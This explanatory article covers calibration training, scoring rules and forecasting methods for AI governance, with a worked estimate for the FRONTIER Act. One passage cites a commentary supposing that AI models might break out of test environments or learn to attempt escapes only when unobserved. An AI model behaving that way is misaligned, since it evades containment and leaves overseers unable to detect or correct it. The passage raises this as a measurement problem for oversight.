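# Calibration Training and Prediction Track Records in AI Governance

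## Judgment in AI governance and how forecasts are measured

AI governance is the study and practice of steering how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, company policies, technical standards and international agreements. People who work in it, at think tanks, universities, foundations, ministries and AI companies, spend much of their time advising on which bills to support, which promises to rely on and how to write rules. Their advice depends on beliefs about what will happen, and usually nobody checks those beliefs afterwards. Some people in the field have therefore borrowed methods from forecasting research, where checking is routine. They hope to improve policy judgment, the ability to choose well among policy questions, positions and actions under uncertainty. Forecasting is the part of that ability that is easiest to score.

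### How much of a policy judgment is a forecast

On July 23, 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the US Congress. The bill would set national rules for developers of the most advanced AI models. It had five original cosponsors and support from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A researcher deciding whether to spend weeks on detailed comments would want to know the bill's chances, and that question translates almost directly into the forecast "The House will pass H.R. 9925 before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027." The resolution criteria, the written rule for when and by what source a prediction counts as true or false, need only one more line because Congress publishes its votes. Recent bills also provide a rough base rate, which is how often events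 of a given kind have happened in comparable past cases. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One summer's bills are a small sample, but they suggest a low probability.

Forecasts about whether a company will keep a commitment are harder to score, because somebody has to decide what keeping it means. Nobody can score a promise to "test models thoroughly before release", but it is easy to score a promise to publish a risk assessment on or before release day. The FRONTIER Act would make more promises scorable. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and undergo an independent compliance audit every year, with a redacted version of the audit report made public. A forecaster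 could then predict that "Company X's first audit report will list at least one breach of its framework." The result would depend on what the auditor finds and what the company leaves unredacted, so the forecast would be close to the question of whether the company kept its commitment, but not identical to it.

The third kind of judgment, whether a rule would reduce a risk, is the hardest to score as a forecast. The FRONTIER Act targets catastrophic risk, which it defines by incidents with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of such an incident is 2% without the law and 1% with it. Halving the risk would be a large success, but the chance of ten years with no incident would be about 82% without the law and 90% with it. A decade without an incident would therefore be weak evidence that the law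 had worked, and nobody could observe the same decade without the law for comparison.

Researchers can settle for forecasting something countable, such as the number of safety incidents that developers report. They can then make a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome if some other event or policy occurs. For example, they could estimate how likely reported incidents are to fall by half within two years if the Act becomes law. But reported incidents could fall while the risk grew. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 commentary from the Canary Institute, gives the example of AI models that break out of their test environments. Developers might stop seeing escapes because they had trained models not to try, or because models had learned to try only when unobserved, and reports would fall in either case.

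Sometimes the methods needed to measure an outcome don't exist yet. OpenAI has proposed its own federal framework, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the framework's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that have not been developed. A researcher can still forecast whether a standards body will publish such a method by a given date. This question is narrower than whether the framework would make anyone safer, but it will be answered by that date. Probabilities can't settle how much risk is worth accepting for how much benefit, which is part of choosing a policy and is discussed later.

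### Why ordinary work gives so little feedback

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, but a policy analyst may wait two years for a vote, and by then the bill has changed and the analyst has moved to another job. Worse, analysts often give no number to check. At a June 2026 panel covered by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania professor who has studied expert prediction for decades, complained that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Whoever uses it can claim to have been right either way. Tetlock also pointed to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, once something has happened, that it was predictable all along.

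Experts with high reputations also have little to gain from making numerical forecasts. In Tetlock's words, "The best they can do is tie", and they lose status if they are wrong. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, makes a similar point about working life in general, where the rewards for sounding confident, being entertaining or showing loyalty to a group often far outweigh the rewards for accuracy.

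Four practices are meant to supply the missing feedback. In a calibration exercise, people assign probabilities to many questions with known answers, then compare their confidence with their results. A private prediction log is a dated record of one person's probabilities, reasons and outcomes. Some organizations have staff make numerical forecasts about the results of their own work, such as whether a grant will reach its goal, and score those forecasts later. In a forecasting work test, job applicants complete a sample forecasting task, which the employer grades.

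### Where the practices came from

Scoring rules and calibration training developed in neighbouring fields. Glenn Brier published the Brier score in 1950. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts how researchers in the 1970s turned the scoring of probabilities into a systematic method with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology. Meanwhile, psychologists were finding that people's confidence far exceeded their accuracy. In 1980 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published what became the classic training exercise for correcting this. Royal Dutch Shell adopted calibration training for its geologists, who had to estimate the odds that a site held oil.

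The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, sponsored the largest test of forecasting judgment, a four-year geopolitical tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes hundreds of questions on topics as different as regime change, the Eurozone crisis and infectious disease, with competitors updating their probabilities daily. Ordinary volunteers took part, and the pooled forecasts of the best of them repeatedly beat those of professional analysts with access to classified information. Tetlock, whose team recruited many of these volunteers, called the top performers superforecasters. The tournament also tested short training courses, and the section on teaching covers the results.

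The methods soon spread to philanthropy. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, was already putting probabilities on its judgments. For instance, it gave one criminal justice campaign a 20% chance of success and, in its work on advanced AI, put a 10% chance on a certain kind of technology arriving within 20 years. By October 2016 it had commissioned a calibration app for staff and the public, and staff had begun attaching forecasts to grants. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, admitted that they had so far put little effort into making sure anyone could score those forecasts later.

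Forecasting tools seem to have reached AI policy largely through people involved in both forecasting and AI policy. Peter Wildeford, for example, co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and has also served on the board of Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely a person's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The usual failure is overconfidence, which means stating probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the outcomes justify. Muehlhauser suggests that statements untrained people make with 90% confidence might typically be true only 70% of the time.

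Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If half the statements on a list are true, someone who answers "50%" to every one is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which are true. A useful forecaster also needs discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Many sources call this "resolution", a word that forecasters also use for settling a question once its outcome is known.

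The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(p_n - y_n)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_n$ the probability for event $n$, and $y_n$ its outcome. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Some papers, including Merkle and Hartman's, add up the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score and makes 2 the worst. Scores from two sources are therefore directly comparable only if both use the same version.

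Why square the gap? Suppose a person believes an event has a 70% chance and wonders what to report. Using the plain gap between probability and outcome, an honest 70% has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a report of 100% has an expected penalty of only 0.30. The plain gap therefore pays people to exaggerate. Squaring removes the temptation. Someone who believes $p$ and reports $q$ can expect a Brier score of

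$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term, $p(1-p)$, does not depend on the report. The first term is zero when the report equals the belief and grows as the report moves away from it in either direction. For the person whose belief is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 90% gives 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.30.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The Brier score is strictly proper, so forecasters who want the best average score have reason to report their beliefs accurately. Someone who mainly wants to finish first among fifty rivals, or never to look foolish in front of a director, may still have reasons to report a different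 probability.

### Splitting the score into three parts

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score breaks into three terms:

**score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome uncertainty**

To compute them, sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out the formulas, which in words come to this:

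- Calibration error: for each group, take the gap between the stated probability and the share of events that happened, and square it. Average over all forecasts.
- Discrimination: for each group, take the gap between the share that happened in that group and the share that happened overall, and square it. Average in the same way.
- Outcome uncertainty: multiply the overall share that happened by the share that did not. The forecaster has no influence on this term.

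Imagine ten events, of which five occur. Person A gives all ten a 50% chance. Person B gives five events an 80% chance, of which four occur, and the other five a 20% chance, of which one occurs. Person C sorts the events as B does but gives them chances of 95% and 5%.

| | Calibration error | Discrimination | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
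| Person B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Person C | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B is far more useful. In B's high group, 80% of events occurred, compared with 50% overall. Squaring that difference of 0.3 gives a discrimination of 0.09, and the low group gives the same figure. C's discrimination is also 0.09, because this term depends on how the events are sorted, not on how bold the stated numbers are. The boldness shows up in calibration error, where C said 95% but 80% happened, a gap of 0.15, or 0.0225 when squared. C's penalty is slightly smaller than B's on each of the eight events that went as expected (0.0025 against 0.04), but larger on each of the two surprises (0.9025 against 0.64), and those two events outweigh the gains from the other eight.

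Overconfidence about one group of events can ruin an otherwise good forecasting record. Siegert describes a hypothetical forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and reports it, except for events with a 55% chance, which make up a sixth of the total and get a forecast of 100%. The resulting calibration error (0.034) outweighs the discrimination (0.029), so this forecaster scores slightly worse than someone who always forecasts the overall average of 30%.

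Ten events are far too few to tell B from C in practice. If one of the two surprises had gone the other way, C would have scored 0.0925 and B 0.10, putting C, the bolder forecaster, ahead. Larger samples help only slowly. Few policy researchers will ever have 250 resolved forecasts about AI legislation, and even that many gives an imprecise estimate. When Siegert simulated 250 forecasts by the flawed forecaster 100 times, the estimates of calibration error had a standard deviation of about 0.012 around a true value of 0.034.

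Another weakness of the split into three terms is that it suits repeated events of one kind, such as rain, better than the mixed questions of policy work. Merkle and Hartman warn that with mixed questions, the choice of which answer counts as the event is arbitrary but changes the results. In the example of the ten events, the five unlikely ones can be reworded as negatives, so that "the bill will pass" becomes "the bill will not pass". Person B then says 80% for all ten events, and eight of them occur. B's Brier score is still 0.16, but the discrimination drops from 0.09 to zero. Person A, who was perfectly calibrated before the rewording, now has a calibration error of 0.09 for saying 50% about things that happened 80% of the time. Merkle and Hartman propose averaging the terms over many possible labellings. For a person with a short list of mixed questions, the total score is more reliable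 than the separate terms.

Even the total score means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were. If 5 of every 100 AI bills became law, a person who gave every bill a 5% chance would score 0.0475, far better than B, without distinguishing the bills more likely to pass from the others.

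## Running a calibration exercise

A calibration exercise gives a policy analyst feedback within minutes instead of years. Anyone with a spreadsheet and a list of questions with known answers can run one. Researchers disagree about how much trainees learn from it beyond stating lower confidence levels.

### From answers to a curve

Imagine a trainee who marks 100 statements as true or false and gives each answer a confidence between 50% (a pure guess) and 100% (certainty). The mentor sorts the answers by stated confidence and counts how many in each group were right:

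| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 80% | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives the calibration curve. For a well-calibrated person, the points lie on the diagonal. Here the curve rises only from 50% to 70%, which is typical of overconfidence. The mentor can also calculate a single figure for overconfidence by subtracting the overall share right (60%) from the average confidence (70%), which gives ten percentage points.

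This trainee clearly knows something, because the 90% answers were right more often than the 60% answers. But the Brier score is exactly 0.25, the same as for someone who says 50% every time, because in each group overconfidence raises the score by as much as the trainee's knowledge lowers it. If the trainee had moved every stated probability halfway towards 50%, so that 90% became 70% and 80% became 65%, the curve would lie on the diagonal and the score would be 0.235.

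A small group of answers can give a misleading picture of calibration. A person who is perfectly calibrated at 70% will usually get anywhere from five to nine answers right out of ten. With 50 answers, the share of correct answers will still usually range from about 57% to 83%. It makes sense to pool answers over several sessions and to look at the most confident group first, because serious overconfidence shows up soonest there. A calibrated person who gives ten answers at 90% confidence will get six or fewer right only about 1% of the time.

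The trainee then studies the curve and tries again with new questions. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 experiment, people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions, and after every session they received a personal curve and had a discussion of five to ten minutes. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) reports that most of the improvement seems to have come from the first session.

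Some trainees can't tell whether "fairly sure" means 65% or 85%. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) describes a method called the equivalent bet, which is taught by Hubbard Decision Research, a company that sells calibration training. The trainee imagines two ways to win $1,000, either by being right about the answer or by spinning a wheel that pays out with the stated probability. Someone who says 90% but would rather spin the wheel is less than 90% sure and should lower the number until the two bets look equally good, while someone who would rather bet on the answer should raise it. The course also includes a "premortem", in which trainees assume that their answer is wrong, explain why it might be, and adjust.

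### Choosing the questions

True/false questions let trainees use the whole range of confidence, so their answers can be plotted as a calibration curve. For questions with numerical answers, trainees usually give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer. Muir (2019), writing for the training site Clearer Thinking, suggests giving ten such ranges and checking whether nine contain the right answer. This is a rough check, since even a calibrated person will get eight or fewer right about a quarter of the time.

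Ranges suit many of the numbers in policy work, such as what it costs to train a model or how long a ministry takes to write a rule. But the share of ranges that contain the true value is easy to manipulate. A trainee asked for ten 90% ranges can give nine absurdly wide ones and one absurdly narrow one, and get exactly nine right. A standard remedy is to score each 90% range by its width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, with lower scores better. If the true cost of a project is $210 million, a range of $100 million to $200 million scores 100 + 20 × 10 = 300, while a range of $80 million to $260 million scores 180. If the true cost were $150 million, the narrower range would score better, at 100 against 180.

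The same person can look overconfident when giving ranges and underconfident when answering true/false questions. Kelly and Mandel gave 70 Canadian intelligence analysts both kinds of question about the populations of large cities. Before training, the analysts' 90% ranges were far too narrow, but they were right on true/false questions more often than they expected. A mentor who used only one format would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other, so both are worth including.

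Trivia questions are plentiful, and nobody's professional pride depends on the answers, but they can be tedious. Comments on *New web app for calibration training*, a forum announcement, include a joke about having become better calibrated on European football and a complaint about questions so vague that it was unclear which sport they concerned. Policy facts are more useful to learn. A mentor in AI governance could ask whether any of the AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September, or ask for a 90% range for the number of original cosponsors of the FRONTIER Act. Such questions take time to write, and each works only once per trainee.

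A quiz on policy facts is also limited in what it can cover. Sage, a small organization that builds forecasting tools, once ran a pilot to pay forecasters to answer questions that mattered for research. In *Quantified Intuitions*, the launch post for its later training site, Sage said the pilot had not gone well, partly because it was hard to write resolvable questions about the main disagreements in AI governance. A mentor will have the same problem when writing questions about a bill's merits rather than its dates and thresholds. A later section discusses whether practice on general questions helps with specialist ones.

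A third option is pastcasting, Sage's term for forecasting a question that has already resolved as if it were still open. Sage takes its questions from Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, and *Introducing Pastcasting* describes a button for skipping any question whose outcome the user remembers. Pastcasting is closer to policy work than a quiz is, because the trainee has to weigh evidence about something that could have gone either way. People in AI policy remember the big votes, so older events or legislation in unfamiliar countries would work better. The trainee also has to avoid reading anything published after the date of the forecast.

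### Tools that still work

Calibration tools tend to disappear. A community page, LessWrong's *Calibration*, listed seven dead or unmaintained exercises when its editors last updated it in April 2025. It listed Calibrate Your Judgment, the app that Open Philanthropy commissioned, among the live ones. According to *Increasing the accuracy of our judgments*, the app contains thousands of questions, enough for many hours of practice, and charts the user's progress. Users must sign in so the app can save their results. After complaints, Open Philanthropy revised the questions that ask for ranges.

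Sage's Quantified Intuitions, also on the live list, has the pastcasting tool and a smaller but more modern game in which users give ranges for facts about the world. Sage also made an add-on for the flashcard program Anki, announced in *Anki with Uncertainty*, that turns any set of cards with numerical answers into calibration practice. It would suit a mentor who wants to build up a set of AI policy facts over time.

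*AI Calibration Training* is a web page where participants give 90% ranges for questions about AI computing power, dates, benchmarks and costs. Each answer earns up to 100 points. A range that contains the true value gets a base score plus a bonus for being narrow, and a miss gets a penalty that grows with the size of the error. Groups that prefer paper can use the forty trivia questions Galef compiled to accompany *The Scout Mindset*, a book on reasoning.

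### How overconfident officials are

The largest public set of probability judgments by national security professionals comes from exercises like these. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were studying at four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College, and took the survey in 19 groups between 2015 and 2023. About three-quarters were military officers and the rest were civilians. In most groups more than 90% of those invited took part, so the results don't come only from people who enjoy such exercises.

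Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. A typical statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance were true about 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When officials claimed complete certainty by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

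The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of the officials scored worse than the 0.25 they would have received for answering 50% throughout. Their curve still rose, like the imaginary trainee's above, so they could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence outweighed the benefit. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better by moving every answer closer to 50%.

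The officials were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys online, so a career in national security did not seem to help. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the IARPA tournament, were much better calibrated. Events they called 95% likely happened about 85% of the time, against 62% for the officials. This comparison is less fair, because the volunteers were forecasting real events in a contest, with time to read up, while the officials were answering a quick survey.

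Friedman gave some officials one version of a question and others its reverse, for example whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, or ISIS more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%, but they added up to 110%, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 of the 280 questions. People seem to find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false. A list of mostly false statements will therefore make trainees look more overconfident than a balanced list would. Mentors can avoid this by tossing a coin to decide which version of each statement to use.

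Friedman also checked whether officials show the same bias in forecasts as in quizzes about facts. They were even more overconfident on 2,546 forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. The forecasts may have been harder questions, so the size of the difference means little. Officials were also overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

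### The two-minute briefing

Friedman could survey each official only once, which ruled out the usual cycle of practice and feedback. Instead, 689 randomly chosen officials read a briefing before they started, while 643 did not. The briefing showed the calibration curve of earlier participants and explained that they had been badly overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. Reading it took two minutes on average.

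Officials who spent two minutes reading about overconfidence averaged a Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for those who didn't. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a lot for such a short reading. Still, those who did the reading would have done better on average by answering 50% to every question, which gives a score of 0.25.

The improvement came almost entirely from officials giving more cautious answers. With the briefing, their answers were on average 23 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 28 points without it. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to this shift, though the margin of error is wide (65% to 148%).

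Trainees can improve their Brier scores through caution alone. Suppose a trainee gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets six right. Each correct answer adds 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.81, so the Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. If the trainee had given the same answers at 60%, each correct one would add 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36, and the score would improve to 0.24. The trainee would have learned nothing about the subject and would be no better at telling true statements from false ones. The change would still help someone who relies on the trainee's advice, because claims that are right six times in ten would no longer be presented as nearly certain.

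The Behavioural Insights Team, in *Stay calibrated* (2025), argues that identifying hundreds of thinking errors doesn't reliably improve real decisions. Friedman's briefing may have worked because it covered only one error and which way to correct it, and people could apply the advice at once to exactly the kind of question it described. But because the officials took the survey immediately after reading the briefing, we don't know whether the effect lasted even a week. Friedman says such briefings may only prime people for a short time without improving their skill. The survey also tested only first impressions, whereas a written assessment usually goes through research and review by colleagues.

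### What feedback changes and what teaching changes

A briefing may mainly make people more cautious. Stone and Opel tested what would make them better at telling true from false, using 84 psychology students who knew little about art history. The students saw 100 slides of artworks, half easy and half hard, and gave the probability that each came from the later of two periods. They then split into three groups for 45 minutes. One group received personal feedback. Each student in it saw their own calibration curve and spent a few minutes discussing it with a researcher, who advised against extreme numbers where they weren't justified. Another group attended a half-hour lecture on art history, and the third did an unrelated task. Finally, everyone judged 100 new slides.

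| | Personal feedback | Lecture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Discrimination, hard slides | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Brier score, hard slides | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Feedback on performance reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination on the hard slides, where it also raised the share of correct answers from 57% to 71%. On the easy slides, it made students more overconfident, apparently because they overestimated how much they had learned. This should worry anyone who trains policy researchers, since most of that training resembles the lecture in that researchers read about a subject but are not tested on how far to trust what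 they have learned.

The lecture group was also the only one whose overall (Brier) score on the hard slides improved clearly more than that of students with neither kind of training. The evidence for personal feedback is weaker. It reduced overconfidence only slightly more than no training did on the hard slides, and not reliably more on the easy ones. With 25 to 30 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect or exaggerated one.

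Kelly and Mandel tested a much longer programme, the Hubbard Decision Research course, on 70 professional analysts. The course lasts three to four hours and includes videos, the equivalent bet, premortems and repeated quizzes with feedback. About a week before the course and a few days after it, the analysts answered 20 true/false questions and gave 20 ranges, all about city populations.

The course reduced overconfidence on the ranges by 1.17 standard deviations, a large effect. On the true/false questions, analysts had been underconfident from the start and became more so, by 0.37 standard deviations. Their accuracy on these questions fell slightly, from 80% to 76%, so their confidence must have dropped by more than four percentage points. The analysts who improved most on one task did not tend to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course taught people to be less confident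 without making them better at judging how confident to be.

After the course, the analysts' ranges were still too narrow, while their true/false answers were underconfident. These errors nearly cancel out when the two tasks are averaged, so the combined result shows overconfidence falling from 21 points to 1. The paper's averages imply that even after the course, the analysts' 90% ranges contained the right figure only about three-quarters of the time, or less.

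*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports the most discouraging result. In two experiments, 610 and 871 participants chose the larger of two cities and stated their confidence. Some learned after each question whether they were right. Others also received a score for each answer and, after each block of questions, a summary of how over- or underconfident they had been. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration compared with a control group. People who scored higher on a measure of open-minded thinking were better calibrated overall, but they didn't improve more than others.

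This matters for the choice of tools because the score, the Practical scoring rule, comes from *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018), and Greenberg led the development of the app Calibrate Your Judgment. Martin and Mandel didn't test the app itself, which offers a far wider range of questions, but their result is a reason to doubt that watching a score go up and down is enough.

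However, *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) found that less than 30 minutes of the app's more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence. The 153 participants, all business students, made 52 forecasts about college football. The study has the advantage of using real forecasts made over 11 weeks, but it was exploratory and relied on statistically matching similar students, so it deserves less weight than a large experiment with a control group.

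### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how confident people were to begin with. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the "hard–easy effect". Stone and Opel cite one estimate that the crossover is at about 77% correct. Friedman's officials faced hard questions and were extremely overconfident, so almost any push towards caution was bound to help. Kelly and Mandel's analysts got 80% of the true/false questions right before training, and the same push made them worse.

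The studies also gave different kinds of help. Friedman's briefing told people what to do, and Stone and Opel's researchers explained each student's curve in person and had the student repeat the advice back. Martin and Mandel's participants got scores and summaries but had to work out for themselves what to change. Martin and Mandel suggest that the training methods that have worked usually need long sessions with experienced facilitators. That can't be the whole explanation, because Friedman's briefing took two minutes and had no facilitator. Clear advice about which way to adjust may matter more than the amount of feedback, but nobody has compared the two directly.

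Study design explains some of the rest. Kelly and Mandel had no untrained group, so part of the improvement on ranges could have come from taking a similar test twice. In Stone and Opel's experiment, untrained students also became slightly less overconfident the second time. Practice alone is unlikely to explain an effect as large as 1.17 standard deviations, but the course's true effect may well be smaller.

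### When a trainee overcorrects

Friedman advises officials who think something is likely to treat the chances as closer to 60% than 90%. This was good advice for his survey, but it can worsen scores on easier questions. Suppose the trainee from the earlier example, who improved their score by learning to say 60% instead of 90%, answers ten easier questions and gets nine right. Saying 60% each time gives a Brier score of 0.18, twice the 0.09 they would have got by saying 90%.

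People's calibration may change when they return to work from a training course. David Mandel and Alan Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian government intelligence unit and found them underconfident, as Friedman notes. Kelly and Mandel suggest that analysts may hedge at work to avoid blame. Nobody is blamed for a wrong answer in an anonymous quiz, so the same analyst can be overconfident there and underconfident in a written report. Such an analyst needs to hear about both errors, because a course that warns only against overconfidence could make the reports worse.

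Training materials often do more to lower people's confidence than to raise it. The course that Kelly and Mandel tested spent far more time on overconfidence than on underconfidence, and its premortem asked only for reasons an answer might be wrong. The choice of practice questions can have the same effect. Stone and Opel describe a 1987 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues in which people first answered five questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned how badly they had done leaned slightly towards underconfidence on the next 30 questions. A mentor who opens with trick questions may get the same result.

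The Brier score alone won't reveal underconfidence, because an underconfident trainee's score can keep improving on hard questions. A mentor should draw separate curves for easy and hard questions and look for groups where the share right is well above the stated confidence. Another sign is that the trainee stops giving high probabilities. After feedback, Stone and Opel's students gave mostly probabilities between 30% and 70%, while students in the other groups used 0% and 100% more than any other answers. When trainees give ranges, the warning sign is that someone's ranges always contain the answer. A calibrated person will get 20 hits out of 20 about 12% of the time, but 40 out of 40 only about 1.5% of the time.

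It also helps to include a few questions whose answers the trainee certainly knows, such as whether a bill must pass both the House and the Senate to become law. A policy researcher who gives that a 75% chance is following a rule about sounding cautious. The equivalent bet can reveal this underconfidence as well as overconfidence. The mentor can ask whether the trainee would rather win $1,000 if the answer is right or spin a wheel that pays $1,000 with a 75% chance. If the trainee picks the answer without hesitation, the probability should be higher.

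## Teaching forecasting methods

Forecasting courses try to improve people's answers, whereas calibration exercises mostly teach people how far to trust the answers they already have. The best-studied course is from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's tournament team, which gave randomly chosen volunteers less than an hour of training and then scored their forecasts for months. The course taught people to start from a base rate, adjust it for the specific case, average independent estimates, update as evidence arrives and review their errors. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, reported that the training improved both calibration and discrimination, whereas personal feedback had improved only calibration among Stone and Opel's students. Other researchers have since argued that much of the gain came from when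 people made their forecasts and which questions they picked.

### Choosing a base rate

Forecasters can usually choose between several base rates. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, illustrate this with the US intelligence assessments before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which put a high probability on Iraq having programmes for weapons of mass destruction. At the time, 8 of the world's 194 countries (about 4%) had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them. Including chemical and biological weapons raises the count to 26 countries, or 13%. In the Middle East alone, it was 3 of 18 countries, or 17%. Chang and colleagues found no sign that the analysts had considered any such figure. They argue that the gap between the base rate and near-certainty should at least have made the analysts hesitate.

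The 17% figure alone couldn't have settled the matter, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and most of its neighbours had not. It is also the share of countries that have such weapons, while the analysts needed to know how often a country in Iraq's position restarts a weapons programme within a few years. But anyone who starts at 17% and ends at 95% has to explain which evidence justifies the increase, and in 2002 that evidence was weaker than it looked.

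### A worked example: the FRONTIER Act

A researcher in mid-September 2026 might want to forecast whether the President will sign H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, by January 3, 2027. The researcher could start with Saxena's count, which found that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor. Most bills fail in committee, so if anything this comparison overstates the chances of a bill introduced on July 23.

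Laplace's rule of succession, a common correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. None out of eleven then becomes 1 in 13, or about 8%, rather than zero. That is only the chance of reaching the floor, so the estimate must also account for everything that has to happen afterwards. In the table below, only the first row is based on data. The other figures are guesses of the kind a researcher would have to make and defend.

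| Step | Reason | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate for reaching the House floor | None of eleven AI bills had done so | 8% |
| Adjust for time | The bill has three and a half months left, longer than most of the eleven had had | 12% |
| Adjust for support | It has sponsors from both parties | 15% |
| The House passes it, if it reaches the floor (85%) | Leaders seldom schedule a vote they expect to lose | 13% |
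| The Senate passes the same text in time, if the House does (25%) | Few working weeks remain, and senators may want changes | 3% |
| The President signs by January 3, if both chambers pass it (80%) | A bill passed in the last days could reach the White House too late | 2.5% |

Someone who began with the bill's strengths, such as its bipartisan support, topical subject and careful drafting, could easily have estimated 30%. Starting from the base rate keeps the estimate low unless the researcher can name a reason to raise it. It also shows which guesses matter. If the bill's chance in the Senate were 50% instead of 25%, the estimate would double to 5%, which probably wouldn't change anyone's plans.

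The adjustment for bipartisan support is easy to get wrong. An adjustment should reflect only how this bill differs from the others in the comparison. If most of the eleven bills also had sponsors from both parties, their failure to reach the floor already reflects any benefit from that support, and the researcher should remove the adjustment. The final estimate would then be 2%.

The wording of the question matters more than any of these numbers. Congress often copies the text of one bill into another, larger one. If it did that here, the President would never sign H.R. 9925 and the forecast would resolve as "no", even though the Act's rules had become law. A researcher deciding whether to comment on the draft cares about the rules, and should forecast both whether H.R. 9925 will be signed and whether its rules will become law through any bill.

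### Averaging and updating

The next step is to ask other people for their estimates. Suppose two colleagues, without seeing the first estimate, arrive at 1% and 7%. The average of the three is 3.5%. Colleagues should write down their numbers before they talk, because the first figure mentioned tends to pull the others towards it.

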